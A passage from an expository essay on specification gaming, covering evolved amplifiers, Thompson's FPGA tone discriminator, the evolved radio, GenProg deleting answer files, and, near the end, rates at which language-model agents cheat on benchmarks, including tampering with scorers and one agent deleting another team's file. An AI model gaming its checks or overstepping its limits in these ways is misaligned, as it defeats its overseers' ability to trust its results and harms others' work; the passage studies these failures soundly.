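The excess supply current was a bad trade-off that arose because the score penalized current too lightly. A longer run would have been unlikely to reduce it, and changing the scale solved the problem. The excess bias current may only be the result of an incomplete search. The real LM124 typically has a lower bias current and far more gain, so low bias current and high gain don't conflict in principle. However, according to the slides, offset voltage, supply current and bias current all become harder to control as gain rises, so the excess could also be a compromise. Continuing the run would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the bias current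 fell below 80 nA while everything else stayed within its limits, the search had stopped too early.

The first run's circuit has one part that could be gaming, a current source of 13.7 picoamperes. This is a hundred-millionth of the largest source in the same circuit. The group had narrowed the range for resistors and capacitors, but evidently not for current sources. On a real chip, the leakage through a transistor can easily exceed 13.7 picoamperes, especially when the chip is hot. The circuit also has several resistors of a billion ohms, although experimenters sometimes add such resistors because SPICE needs a path for steady current at every junction. Repeating the simulation without the tiny source would show whether the amplifier depends on it or whether it is a harmless leftover.

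### What it costs to test the corners

The conditions a circuit must work under vary along many dimensions, and engineers call the extremes corners. Koza and colleagues give the example of a circuit that must work from −40 to 105 degrees Celsius, not just at a room temperature of 27. It may also have to work when the battery delivers 90 or 110 percent of its nominal voltage, when a component's value is 25 percent higher or lower than intended, or when the transistors come out of the factory unusually fast or slow.

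Testing a circuit at two extremes of temperature takes twice the computing time of testing it at one temperature, and adding the nominal value makes it three times. Each additional variable multiplies the number of combinations, so two extremes each for temperature, supply voltage, component values, transistor speed and load give 2⁵ = 32. Covering them all in each of five fixtures would require 160 simulations per candidate.

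The amplifier project largely avoided this burden. McConaghy and Gielen say it added corners for environmental conditions and, very roughly, for manufacturing variation. But the 16 elements include only two corners, both for the load, and none for temperature or supply voltage.

McConaghy and Gielen estimated how long a thorough test would take. They assumed 100 million candidates, eight corners, ten random samples of manufacturing variation per corner, and one minute per simulation. On 1,000 computers running at 1 GHz, this comes to about 15 years. Including the parasitic effects of the layout could make each simulation ten times slower, raising the total to 152 years. They considered ten samples per corner optimistic. They didn't expect faster computers alone to solve the problem, because each new generation of chips also needs more detailed models.

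Testing a circuit at the usual "fast" and "slow" transistor corners might still miss some failures. McConaghy and Gielen warn that these corners suit digital circuits but don't reliably bracket the variation in analog performance, so an analog circuit can pass at both corners and fail in between.

How the experimenters combine the results also matters. *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation*, a 2004 paper from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory by Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues, reports that Horrocks and Khalifa were the first to evolve circuits under many manufacturing variations, in 1996, and that they used the average score. With an average, a circuit that works perfectly at nine corners and not at all at the tenth still scores 90 percent. Industrial sizing tools use the worst result instead, which would give this circuit zero.

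Some methods take less computation than testing every candidate under every condition. *Variation-Aware Structural Synthesis of Analog Circuits* describes an extension of McConaghy's MOJITO that searches at several levels of strictness at once, with a different number of manufacturing corners at each level. One run returned 78,643 designs with different trade-offs between power, area, performance and yield, the share of manufactured chips that work.

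Stoica and colleagues often evolved logic gates under nominal conditions and checked the corners afterwards. Most of the gates still worked when the supply voltage changed by 10 percent and at temperatures from −20 to 200 degrees, so a search that ignores the corners doesn't always produce a fragile circuit. But logic gates are an easy case because they only have to keep high and low voltages apart, while an amplifier has to reproduce every voltage in between.

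### Circuits that worked only in the simulation

Stoica and colleagues observed that evolved designs, both their own and other people's, do not normally work outside the model and the narrow conditions in which they evolved. They gave three examples of logic gates that passed their tests.

The first is an OR gate, whose output should be 1 when at least one input is 1. The gate gave the right output in a test that used the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 once each, in that order. But the output of an OR gate changes only once in such a test, from 0 to 1, so the test didn't measure how quickly it falls back to 0. When the researchers tried all the transitions, the output fell very slowly. Six of the twelve possible transitions between input pairs change the output, and a sequence of seven inputs can cover all six.

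The second example, a NAND gate, gave correct outputs when the test lasted microseconds and wrong ones when it lasted seconds. Some of the group's gates worked only if the inputs switched before stored charge drained away. A human designer assumes that a logic gate will hold its output as long as the inputs stay the same, but nobody had included that requirement in the fitness measure.

The third, an AND gate, worked when its output fed a fixed capacitor, but its output voltage deteriorated when it fed a copy of itself. Logic gates have to drive other gates in almost any real circuit. The search had connected the inputs to transistor terminals that draw current from whatever drives them. When the researchers allowed inputs only at the control terminals, which draw almost no current, the search found gates that could drive each other, and found them almost ten times faster.

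All three are clear cases of specification gaming, but SPICE did not cause them. The researchers found the OR and NAND faults by running longer or more varied simulations, so a better test would have caught those faults without anyone having to build the circuits.

Errors in the simulator itself are harder to catch. In *Mixtrinsic Evolution*, Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen (2000) evolved AND gates in SPICE and then loaded two of the best onto a chip with programmable connections between transistors. The gate with the highest score in simulation gave an invalid output on the chip, while the runner-up worked. The researchers list possible causes of such mismatches, including simplified transistor models, missing information about the manufacturing process, and electric charge left over from earlier tests. Conversely, a gate evolved on the chip failed in SPICE.

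McConaghy and Gielen explain why evolved circuits are especially exposed to simulator errors. Transistor models are less accurate in some operating regions, such as the transitions between modes of operation. Experienced designers avoid these regions. They also design each transistor to work in a particular region, and an industrial tool can check that it stays there. A search over topologies doesn't assign each transistor an intended region, so the tool has nothing to check against. If the simulator is wrong in a way that improves the score, selection will favor circuits that depend on the error.

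Layout causes similar problems. In one earlier project, Koza's group evolved the layout along with the circuit and included the chip area in the score. According to McConaghy and Gielen, this made the runs about 30 times slower, and the simulation still left out the parasitic effects of the evolved layout.

Stoica and colleagues wrote that theirs was the first reported custom chip manufactured with an evolved topology. If so, none of the patented transistor circuits that Koza's group had rediscovered by then had been tested on a custom chip. The chip contained a six-transistor gate that acts as NAND or NOR depending on its supply voltage. The search tested output transitions in both directions, simulated 1.5 seconds of operation and allowed inputs only at control terminals. The gate's behavior on the chip agreed well with the simulation.

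In *Automated synthesis of resilient and tamper evident analog circuits*, Kim, Wong and Lipson (2010) evolved analog circuits with no single point of failure. They too built their designs, and they tested the circuits' robustness physically. Both projects succeeded after the researchers made robustness part of the specification.

### The rediscovered patents against a data sheet

A commercial data sheet lists what a customer can count on. Texas Instruments' *LM124-N*, the product page for the amplifier that Koza's group used as its model, gives some idea of how far the evolved version fell short of a commercial part.

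| | Evolved amplifier, first run | LM124 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 40 dB | 100 dB |
| Supply current | 30 mA | 0.175 mA per amplifier (typical) |
| Input bias current | within the 80 nA limit | 45 nA typical, 150 nA maximum |
| Supply voltage | tested at ±15 V | 3 to 32 V |
| Temperature | no requirement | −55 to 125 °C |

The evolved amplifier used about 170 times as much current as the LM124 to deliver a thousandth of the gain. The second run's bias current of 112 nA should be compared with the LM124's typical 45 nA rather than its maximum of 150 nA, because 112 nA is a single simulated value and the maximum allows for differences between individual chips. Texas Instruments' *LM124-N, LM224-N, LM2902-N, LM324-N* (2000), the full data sheet, also says that the LM124 compensates its bias current for temperature and draws the same supply current at any supply voltage from 3 to 30 volts. None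 of the 16 elements would have rewarded either feature.

The patented circuits had even shorter specifications, so most of those with transistors would probably have failed to meet the requirements of a data sheet. The evolved cubing circuit, for instance, has to use the nonlinear response of its components to produce a cubic curve. In a bipolar transistor, the voltage scale of that response is proportional to absolute temperature and grows by 62 percent between −40 and 105 °C. Unless something in the circuit happens to compensate, its output will be wrong at both ends of that range.

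The circuit for testing power supplies draws heavy currents and therefore gets hot. When bipolar transistors share a current, the hottest one tends to take more than its share and gets even hotter. Engineers often prevent this with a small resistor at each transistor. A simulation that keeps all the transistors at the same temperature leaves out this effect, so a search is not rewarded for preventing it with resistors.

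Campbell's filter is more likely to work when built. It needs no power supply, and a ladder between a source resistor and a load resistor tolerates small component errors well. At a frequency where the filter passes as much power as the source can deliver, changing a component slightly in either direction can only reduce the output, so a small error has almost no effect. However, real inductors have some resistance, which a specification with ideal inductors ignores.

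A circuit that fails a data sheet can still match a patent, since a match is mainly one of topology and the inventor's own circuit might also fail with its original values. A fairer test would keep the evolved topology and retune its component values at all the corners, as industrial tools already do for topologies designed by people. Koza's group doesn't appear to have published such a test for the patented circuits. If retuning worked, only the original values would be at fault, and the topology would be a sound rediscovery or alternative. If no values worked, the topology itself would be adequate only under the narrow conditions of the original test.

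## Circuits and antennas tested in physical hardware

A search can avoid a simulator's errors by testing candidates in physical hardware. In the mid-1990s, researchers began loading each candidate circuit onto a real chip, applying a signal and measuring the output. A circuit that scores well on such a test does what the test measures, at least on that chip and in that laboratory. But the temperature, the power supply and even nearby computers can also affect the result. The search can therefore produce a circuit that depends on these conditions, even if the experimenter never wrote them down.

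### Thompson's tone discriminator

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex worked with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with thousands of small logic cells that a computer can rewire by loading a string of bits. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1997), he describes using a genetic algorithm to find a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one. The circuit had to output a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

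Telling the two tones apart would be easy with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor to time the signal, but Thompson provided neither, and many people thought the task was impossible. Each cell responds within about 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, 200,000 times as long.

The search used only a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's 64-by-64 array of cells. Each cell took 18 bits to configure, so each candidate was one of about 10⁵⁴² possible strings of 1,800 bits. No configuration could damage this type of chip, so Thompson did not need to rule any out.

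To score a candidate, the computer played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. An analog circuit added up the output voltage over each burst. If i₁ stands for the readings with the 1 kHz tone and i₁₀ for those with the 10 kHz tone, then

fitness = (1/10) · | k₁ Σ i₁ − k₂ Σ i₁₀ |

A circuit scores well if its average output differs greatly between the tones. Thompson made the constants k₁ and k₂ slightly different so that a plain wire from input to output would score zero. The wire gave a reading about 0.7 percent higher with the slower tone, and with equal constants, that was enough to make it a local optimum from which the search could not escape. Koza's group later had to deal with the same useless circuit in its amplifier project.

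Thompson's earlier attempts had failed because they checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1. With the voltage readings, much smaller improvements raised a circuit's score.

The population was 50 strings. Each generation kept the best one unchanged and bred 49 more, with an average of 2.7 random changes to each. Testing a candidate took five seconds, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

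The best random circuit put out a constant 5 volts and scored above zero only because of noise. By generation 220, the best circuit was mostly copying its input. By generation 1,100, it held a steady 5 volts for the slow tone but still copied the fast one. Later circuits lost this neat behavior and produced strange waveforms that, in Thompson's words, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". Sometime before generation 2,800, the output also switched polarity, which didn't hurt the score because the score didn't depend on the sign of the difference. The last unwanted spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and from then on the circuit looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

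### Cells that mattered without a connection

Thompson then looked for the parts of the circuit that affected its performance. A program froze randomly chosen cells at a constant value, keeping each one frozen if performance didn't suffer. This left 32 cells that he could not freeze without hurting performance.

Some of these cells had no connected path to the output. Freezing most of them had a small effect, such as an occasional false pulse, but freezing one severely disrupted the circuit, even though its result was not sent anywhere. Thompson suggested that the cells affected their neighbors through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

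He and Paul Layzell, a colleague at Sussex, later found that these cells lay on or beside the paths of timing-critical signals. In a simulation, changing the delays on those paths had a similar effect to interfering with the cells.

Thompson and Layzell also found that whenever the input went high, the whole circuit settled into a fixed state within tens of nanoseconds and stayed there. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low again, the output was correct for the length of the pulse that had just ended. They monitored the chip's power consumption and many of its internal signals, and found no activity during the pulse. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy built from separate chips worked. Their best guess was that some unidentified stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse.

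The circuit therefore kept time by a physical property that nobody had designed or could identify, and its behavior changed with its surroundings. During the run, the chip's case was within 5 degrees of 31 °C. At that temperature the circuit had a good safety margin, giving a steady 5 volts for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and 0 volts below 1.6 kHz. Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, and the output began to drop out briefly during the 10 kHz tone. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening, the output pulsed high during the 1 kHz tone.

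Moving the circuit also hurt its performance. When Thompson loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip, the best design's score fell by about 7 percent. However, another member of the population scored within 0.1 percent of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect behavior. Performance also got worse on a second, nominally identical chip. In their review of the field, *On Evolvable Hardware*, Gordon and Bentley therefore describe the design as not portable.

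### Unmodeled physics or an unstated requirement

The best argument that the circuit was legitimate is that Thompson wanted to find out what a search could do with the silicon's actual behavior, without rules about how circuits should look. He called the task a first step, not an application. The circuit worked throughout the 10-degree temperature range in which it evolved, and Thompson argued that "no more could reasonably be expected of it".

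He also argued that the usual rules exist largely for the designer's benefit. People can't solve equations for every interaction on a chip, so they divide a system into parts, limit how the parts affect each other, and design each part separately. A search that measures the finished circuit doesn't need these limits. Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) argued more generally in *Explorations in design space* that conventional methods never consider most possible circuits, and that some of those they ignore may be better. A discriminator with 32 cells and no clock is some evidence for this. Thompson thought a human designer would need considerably more silicon, though he conceded that a genius might prove him wrong.

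*Evolution in Materio* describes an experiment similar to Thompson's that used a physical material, rather than his chip, to distinguish tones of 100 Hz and 5 kHz. Some attempts failed, but at least one produced a working discriminator.

However, the rules of digital design make circuits predictable as well as easier to design. Gordon and Bentley explain that logic gates are amplifiers, and that designers give them enough time to settle at one extreme or the other before using the result. Manufacturers can then guarantee that a design will behave the same way on every chip of that type, within stated limits of temperature and voltage. Thompson's circuit ignores these rules, so it has no such guarantee.

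Most people who configure a mass-produced chip want this guarantee, even if they never mention it. Thompson suggested that such a circuit might decode data sent over a telephone line. Suppose a manufacturer wanted to sell 1,000 receivers and each chip needed another 100 generations of adjustment, as the second corner did. At five seconds per candidate, this would take about seven hours per chip, or most of a year for the whole batch on one test rig, and the receivers could still fail in a cold room.

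The circuit did not game Thompson's goal, since he wanted to see unconstrained use of the physics and openly described its overdependence on particular conditions as the main outstanding problem. For a receiver manufacturer using the same fitness measure, it would be a clear case of specification gaming, because the circuit doesn't work reliably on other chips. The unconnected cells are a poor reason to call it a failure, because they violate only an expectation about how circuits work. An experimenter can test whether evolved circuits have to be unreliable across chips by adding more chips to the experiment.

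### Four chips and the worst score

Thompson had proposed such a test in the original paper. He wanted to test each candidate on about ten chips from different production batches, run at different temperatures and supply voltages. Testing on all the chips at once would take no longer than testing on one.

He first tried this with five chips. According to Gordon and Bentley, he listed the conditions that affected the original circuit, including temperature, power supply, manufacturing variation, output load and position on the chip. He then continued the search from the final population of the original run, holding the five chips at the extremes of these conditions. Some robustness evolved in four out of five cases.

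Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, ran each candidate on four chips of the same type. Silva and Floriano (2009) describe the experiment in detail in *Aplicação de algoritmos evolutivos em circuitos eletrônicos*, a student report from the University of São Paulo. The chips differed in where they were made, their temperature, their power supply and their connection to the computer, and each used a different region of its array. The task was still to distinguish 1 kHz from 10 kHz.

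Each chip got a score E, again based on the difference in average output between the tones, minus a penalty for unwanted switching. As in industrial sizing tools, the candidate's fitness was the worst of the four:

F = min(E₁, E₂, E₃, E₄)

Thompson and Layzell also gave all the chips a 6 MHz clock signal from a single external crystal. Each cell could use the clock or ignore it, and the score did not reward using it.

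The resulting circuit worked on all four chips. It ran for 24 hours without an unwanted transition and kept working when the temperature fell to −50 °C.

| | Original experiment | Four-chip experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Result on one chip | Worst result on four chips |
| Time reference | None supplied | Optional 6 MHz clock |
| Behavior in the cold | Faults at 23.5 °C | Still working at −50 °C |
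| Response to a change of tone | No visible delay | Delay of several input cycles |
| Digital simulation | Does not reproduce the behavior | Reproduces the behavior |

The last row is the most informative. Silva and Floriano report that the new circuit worked in a standard simulator with ideal binary signals and no fine-tuning. The search therefore found a circuit that behaves digitally, although nobody had required it to.

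The new score plausibly explains this. A design that relies on one chip's stray capacitance will do badly on at least one of the others, and its fitness is its lowest score on any chip. The four chips share the same logic functions and clock, so a design that relies on those can do well on all of them. Engineers adopted digital rules partly to make designs work on every copy of a chip, and the search moved toward those rules once the specification also called for designs that work on several chips.

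The resulting circuit is best described as a novel valid design, with behavior that is more conventional than its structure. Its core is a three-cell oscillator. Depending on the input frequency, the oscillator finishes a cycle either in the state where it started or in the opposite one. Other cells turn this difference into a steady output by delaying a signal that feeds back into the circuit. In one cell, the input sometimes changes too close to a clock tick, a fault that digital designers try hard to avoid.

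The new circuit's only apparent drawback is its slower response. The original switched as soon as the tone changed, while the new one needs several cycles. At 1 kHz, a few cycles take only a few milliseconds of the 100-millisecond test, so the score penalized the delay only lightly. A customer who needed an immediate response would have had to specify it.

The two experiments are hard to compare directly because Thompson and Layzell changed more than the number of chips. They also added the clock and the penalty for unwanted switching, and used a simpler search that mutated a single design. The clock alone could explain much of the improvement in the cold, since the original circuit had to keep time with its own temperature-sensitive parts. Running the new search on a single chip, with the clock available, would show how much the other three chips contributed. The five-chip experiment is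 useful here because it started from the original population and also produced more robust circuits.

Some robustness can arise without any change to the score. Thompson argued that a search tends to settle on designs whose close variants also score well, because random changes keep producing those variants. If a hardware fault has the same effect as a mutation, the design will often still work. Gordon and Bentley describe one of Thompson's robot controllers, which tolerated many faulty memory bits because each was equivalent to a mutated bit. But a temperature change, unlike a mutation, affects every cell at once, so there is no reason to expect the same protection. The original circuit went through 5,000 generations of mutation and still had faults at 23.5 °C.

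Physical testing also made the experiment practical. Silva and Floriano say that simulating the new circuit on a PC took over 60,000 times as long as running it. At that rate, simulating one five-second test of the kind Thompson first used would have taken about three and a half days.

### An oscillator that was a radio

An experiment that Jon Bird and Layzell published in 2002 failed much more clearly. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal from a steady power supply, and used Layzell's "evolvable motherboard", on which a computer controls switches that can connect plug-in components in any combination. Hackaday's *How To Evolve A Radio* (2018) reports that the components were ten transistors and that the score rewarded the amplitude and frequency of the output, with a target of 25 kHz.

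Some of the evolved circuits output an oscillating signal that they did not generate. They picked up radio signals from nearby computers and amplified them, using the board's wiring as an antenna. The score depended only on the output voltage, so it could not distinguish these circuits from real oscillators.

These circuits were not what the experimenters expected, and they also failed to meet the intended goal. Thompson's original circuit did distinguish the tones, though only under narrow conditions. A radio does not generate a signal of its own, so its output would stop if someone switched off the computers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), a catalog of such surprises by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, separates misspecified fitness measures from exploited bugs. The radio belongs with the former because neither the board nor the software malfunctioned.

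As with Thompson's circuit, whether the radio counts as a success depends on the goal. Bird and Layzell became interested in it as an example of how a new sense can evolve. They had given the circuits no input, and the search in effect built one. For someone studying how senses evolve, the radio was a better result than the oscillator.

The lesson of the four-chip experiment applies here too. Experimenters could test each candidate in a shielded box, or in two rooms with different equipment, and use the worse score. A circuit that relayed a local signal would then fail at least one test. But experimenters would first have to suspect that the surroundings matter, which is much easier now that a circuit has evolved into a radio.

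### Mixing simulated and physical tests

Stoica's group had seen logic gates evolved in simulation fail on a chip, and a gate evolved on the chip fail in simulation. The second kind of failure matters even if the gate works on the chip, because engineers need to simulate a part before they can build it into a larger design. A gate that works only on the chip where it evolved may also depend on that chip's quirks.

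The group's answer was "mixtrinsic" evolution. As Gordon and Bentley describe it, the computer scores some members of each generation in simulation and the others on the chip. A design that works in only one of the two may score well once, but its descendants will continue to be tested both ways. If each assignment is random and both tests are equally likely, such a design has a 1 in 32 chance of getting the favorable test five times in a row.

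Mixtrinsic evolution removes designs that depend on a simulator's errors or on one chip's peculiarities. It would also remove any design that makes good use of physics missing from the simulator. Thompson's original tone discriminator would not have survived, but the four-chip version probably would have. The method also requires the circuit to behave predictably, which suits an engineer who has to combine it with other parts but gives up the freedom that Thompson was looking for.

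Stoica and his colleagues also suggested rewarding, rather than penalizing, circuits that behave differently in simulation and on the chip. This would direct the search toward behavior that the simulator does not capture.

Neither version covers a condition that both the simulator and the chip tests leave out. If both run at room temperature, a gate that fails in the heat can pass. The engineering magazine Tech Briefs describes an AND gate that evolved for 27 °C and gave a false response that grew as the temperature rose to 180 °C. The researchers then evolved a new gate for 180 °C. They proposed covering a very wide temperature range with several circuits, each for a small part of it, instead of one circuit for the whole range.

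That approach accepts the narrow specification and changes the circuit whenever conditions change. Stoica's group found a drawback in related experiments, where they took circuits that worked perfectly under normal conditions and evolved them further at extreme temperatures. The circuits recovered their function at those temperatures but often did worse when returned to normal conditions, because the score no longer included performance under normal conditions.

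### The ST5 antenna

The search for an antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission used a simulator, and physical tests followed. The mission's three small satellites measured the Earth's magnetic field. Each satellite had to communicate with the ground while spinning, so its antenna had to work over a wide range of directions. The antenna also had to handle separate frequencies for sending and receiving and fit into a small space.

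A team at NASA's Ames Research Center, including Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and Derek Linden, evolved programs that built an antenna from short pieces of wire. A simulator computed how strongly each candidate radiated in the required directions and how well it accepted power from the transmitter. The winning designs looked like bent paper clips. Engineers normally start from a regular shape, such as a helix, whose behavior is easier to analyze.

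The team built the antennas and measured them in a chamber that absorbs radio reflections. The evolved antennas met the mission's requirements and flew on the satellites in March 2006. Engineers had not expected a design like this, but the wire's shape mattered only for producing the radiation pattern the mission needed.

Antennas are easier to simulate accurately than transistor circuits, which may explain why this design still worked when built and many simulated circuits did not. A few pieces of metal wire have far fewer hidden properties than a network of transistors, and the equations that govern them are well known. But Linden had earlier evolved antennas physically, from wires joined by magnetic switches, and those designs used complicated interactions between the wires and the switches that would have been hard to predict in simulation.

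The mission's specification also changed unexpectedly after the team had evolved an antenna for the original orbit. NASA chose a lower orbit, which required good coverage in different directions, so the first antenna was no longer suitable. The team revised the fitness measure and evolved a replacement in about a month, and this second antenna went into space.

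## Catalogs of specification gaming and measured rates

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, maintains a list of specification gaming examples that includes Thompson's tone discriminator and the evolved radio. The other main collection is the catalog of surprises by Lehman and colleagues. Together they describe dozens of ways in which a search can get a good score without doing the intended task. Neither shows how often this happens, because nobody counted the runs in which nothing unusual happened.

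### How the two collections grew

Researchers had mostly shared these stories by word of mouth. When a search exploits a bug, they usually fix the bug and repeat the experiment, so the episode never reaches a paper. Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists in their field and received 90 submissions. They chose 32 first-hand accounts for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, published as a preprint in 2018 and as a journal article in 2020.

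They collected surprising outcomes, meaning ones that differed significantly from what the experimenter expected. Two of their four categories, misspecified fitness measures and exploited bugs, consist mostly of specification gaming. The other two cover valid solutions that exceeded expectations and solutions that resemble those found in nature.

Krakovna uses a narrower criterion, accepting only specification gaming and leaving out results that are merely surprising or poor. She started in April 2018 with 30 examples from earlier lists and has since taken submissions through an online form. By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had about 60. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the list whose newest entry dates from 2021, has 62, and AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence* gives a total of over 70.

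Of the 62 entries, 25 (40 percent) come from evolutionary search or simulated evolution, and 14 of those 25 come from Lehman's collection. Most of the rest involve reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behavior to collect more of a numerical reward. Some experiments account for several entries. One set of simulated creatures accounts for three, for example, and one program-repair system for two. The 40 percent also depends on who sent in examples, so it isn't evidence that evolutionary search games its specifications less often than reinforcement learning does.

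### Three evolved cases

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks in a simulated world with gravity and friction. The search evolved each creature's body together with a small neural network that controlled the forces at its joints. To get creatures that could travel over land, Sims scored each one on its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snakelike movements, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over. Some added a somersault to keep moving forward.

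A rough calculation shows why this worked. When a rigid pole tips over around its foot, its center moves sideways by half the pole's length. The center of a 4-meter pole moves 2 meters, which averages 0.2 meters per second over the test, while a 20-meter pole averages 1 meter per second. A little extra height helps on its own, like the lone capacitor in the filter run, but a leg is useless until several joints move in the right order. Sims fixed this by giving each creature time to settle before he started measuring.

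Peter Krcah later evolved creatures to jump and encountered two such exploits. He first scored the greatest height of a creature's center of gravity, and some creatures evolved into static towers. He then scored how far the block that started closest to the ground rose above it. Some very tall creatures got nearly ten times the earlier scores. They had a heavy head on a long pole, kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. The reward for stacking blocks had the same fault, since it tracked one face of the red block. Scoring the height of the body's lowest point at each moment would not have given the towers or the falls much credit.

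The second case involves a simulator error. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control software for the system that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable, and the software varies the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. The software had to stop the aircraft quickly without putting too much force on the airframe, hook, cable or pilot. Feldt expected good programs to take many generations to evolve, but almost perfect ones appeared nearly at once, even for heavy bombers.

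He could find no bug in the search, so he suspected the simulator. The programs were creating forces too large for the computer to store. A number stored in 16 binary digits, for instance, can go up to 65,535, and adding 1 takes it back to zero. In the same way, the simulator sometimes recorded zero for a force that would have wrecked a real aircraft, and the program got a perfect score for gentleness.

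In the third case, a program interfered with the test. GenProg repairs faulty software by genetic programming, and it normally scores each candidate repair by how many user-written tests it passes. In some experiments, the fitness measure instead compared each candidate's output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although their code was still clearly broken. One candidate had deleted the files with the correct answers, and the test then gave a perfect score to that candidate and all its peers.

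Lehman and colleagues attribute this to how the researchers had written the test. For example, if a test adds up line-by-line differences from the stored answers, the total is zero when there are no lines. The deletion also did more damage than the falling creatures or the landing programs, which had raised only their own scores. Once every candidate has a perfect score, selection can no longer favor a correct repair.

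Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers commonly assume a system's actions can't change the specification. They say this is true in a sandboxed simulator but not in the real world. The assumption was already false for GenProg, whose candidate programs could delete the files that held the answers. The researchers could have prevented this by storing the answers where candidates couldn't write and by counting a missing file as a failure. Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg eventually produced working repairs after researchers tightened the tests or banned certain behaviors.

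Some details of these stories are uncertain. Lehman and colleagues call Feldt's case "Floating-Point Overflow Lands an Airplane", but under the usual standard, a floating-point number that grows too large becomes infinity, not zero. They also describe one GenProg candidate whose file deletion helped the whole population, while in the *Specification Gaming Examples* entry, GenProg deletes the files and then outputs nothing. Although the gaming itself is not in doubt, anecdotes like these are a poor basis for finer questions, such as how quickly a search finds an exploit.

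### Convergence with nature, and other valid surprises

Lehman's category of convergence with biology is the closest counterpart to the patent record, though it does not belong on a list of specification gaming. In one example, Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells of different materials. One robot crawled like an inchworm, using opposing groups of muscle. Another had long, thin limbs stiffened with a bonelike material and moved somewhat like a galloping horse.

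These matches are looser than patent matches because nature has no written claims to compare them with. The experimenters had also supplied two kinds of muscle that contract in opposition, and a stiff and a soft supporting material. The search still had to find where to place them, but robots made of muscle and bone are quite likely to move like animals.

Thomas Ray's Tierra, from 1990, was a population of small programs that copied themselves and competed for computing time and memory, with no fitness measure. Ray expected to tinker for years before anything interesting happened, but the system produced parasites the first time it ran without crashing. These were shorter programs that copied themselves by running their neighbors' copying code. Other programs then evolved resistance to them. Ray had not specified a task, so the parasitism was not specification gaming, although an engineer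 who found it in a commercial system would probably call it cheating.

The category of exceeded expectations includes a direct test of whether a search finds a known human design. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved the connections between two light sensors and two motorized wheels on small physical robots. A well-known book by Valentino Braitenberg describes a simple solution, in which each sensor drives the opposite wheel and the robot steers toward the light. The evolved robots reached the light, but often in other ways, such as backing into it or spinning toward it in loops.

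Watson and Ficici found that a very large part of the search space produces spinning, while Braitenberg's design needs a delicate balance and occupies only a tiny part. Spinning was also a good design because it still worked at high motor speeds, coped better with differences between robots, and was less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner. The search could therefore have missed the human design both because it was harder to find and because it was less reliable under these conditions.

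### Why neither kind of list gives a rate

Lists of human-competitive results, including the tallies of patent matches, contain only successes, while gaming catalogs contain only failures. Lehman's collection includes both but leaves out every run that went as expected. The same optimizer could easily produce entries for all of them.

Suppose researchers use two optimizers, A and B, and record what happens in every run. The numbers are invented.

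| Outcome | Optimizer A | Optimizer B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches a patent or is otherwise human-competitive | 20 | 20 |
| Games the specification | 30 | 30 |
| Works but is unremarkable | 700 | 40 |
| Fails to meet the specification | 250 | 10 |
| Total runs | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share of runs that game the specification | 3% | 30% |

If optimizers A and B each add 20 entries to the list of successes and 30 to the gaming catalog, a reader who sees only these lists can't tell the two optimizers apart, even if B games its specifications ten times as often as A. Comparing the lengths of the lists doesn't reveal how often either optimizer games, because successes and gaming aren't equally likely to be reported. Researchers publish a patent match, but they may fix a bug and forget about it. Some of the 20 successes could also be undetected gaming if, for example, nobody tested the circuits in the cold.

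Cheney's soft robots show one optimizer producing both kinds of result. To save computing time, his simulator took larger time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Some creatures evolved bodies of only a few cells, which sank into the ground between steps before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them out, giving them free energy that let them vibrate across the floor. Krakovna's list includes the vibrating robots but not the galloping one. GenProg has two entries on her list, and an early version won the gold award for automatic bug repair at the 2009 Humies.

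The catalogs prove that these failures can happen, since one case is enough. They also serve as useful checklists for anyone writing a fitness measure. Lehman and colleagues say that a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they selected is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises people. That is a reasonable judgment from experience, but it concerns the share of surprises that involve such a gap, not the share of runs.

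A larger catalog has the same limitation. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents reported in public posts. An automatic classifier labels 217 of them, or 6 percent, as reward hacking, the usual name for specification gaming by AI systems that learn from rewards. This is a share of complaints, and calculating how often agents hack rewards would also require the number of tasks they did without anyone complaining.

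### Measured rates for language-model agents

Several groups have now measured how often agents cheat on fixed sets of tasks. Agents are language models that carry out tasks in many steps, for example by running commands on a computer. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports, for each of 20 models, the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

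*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios belong to 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

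| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
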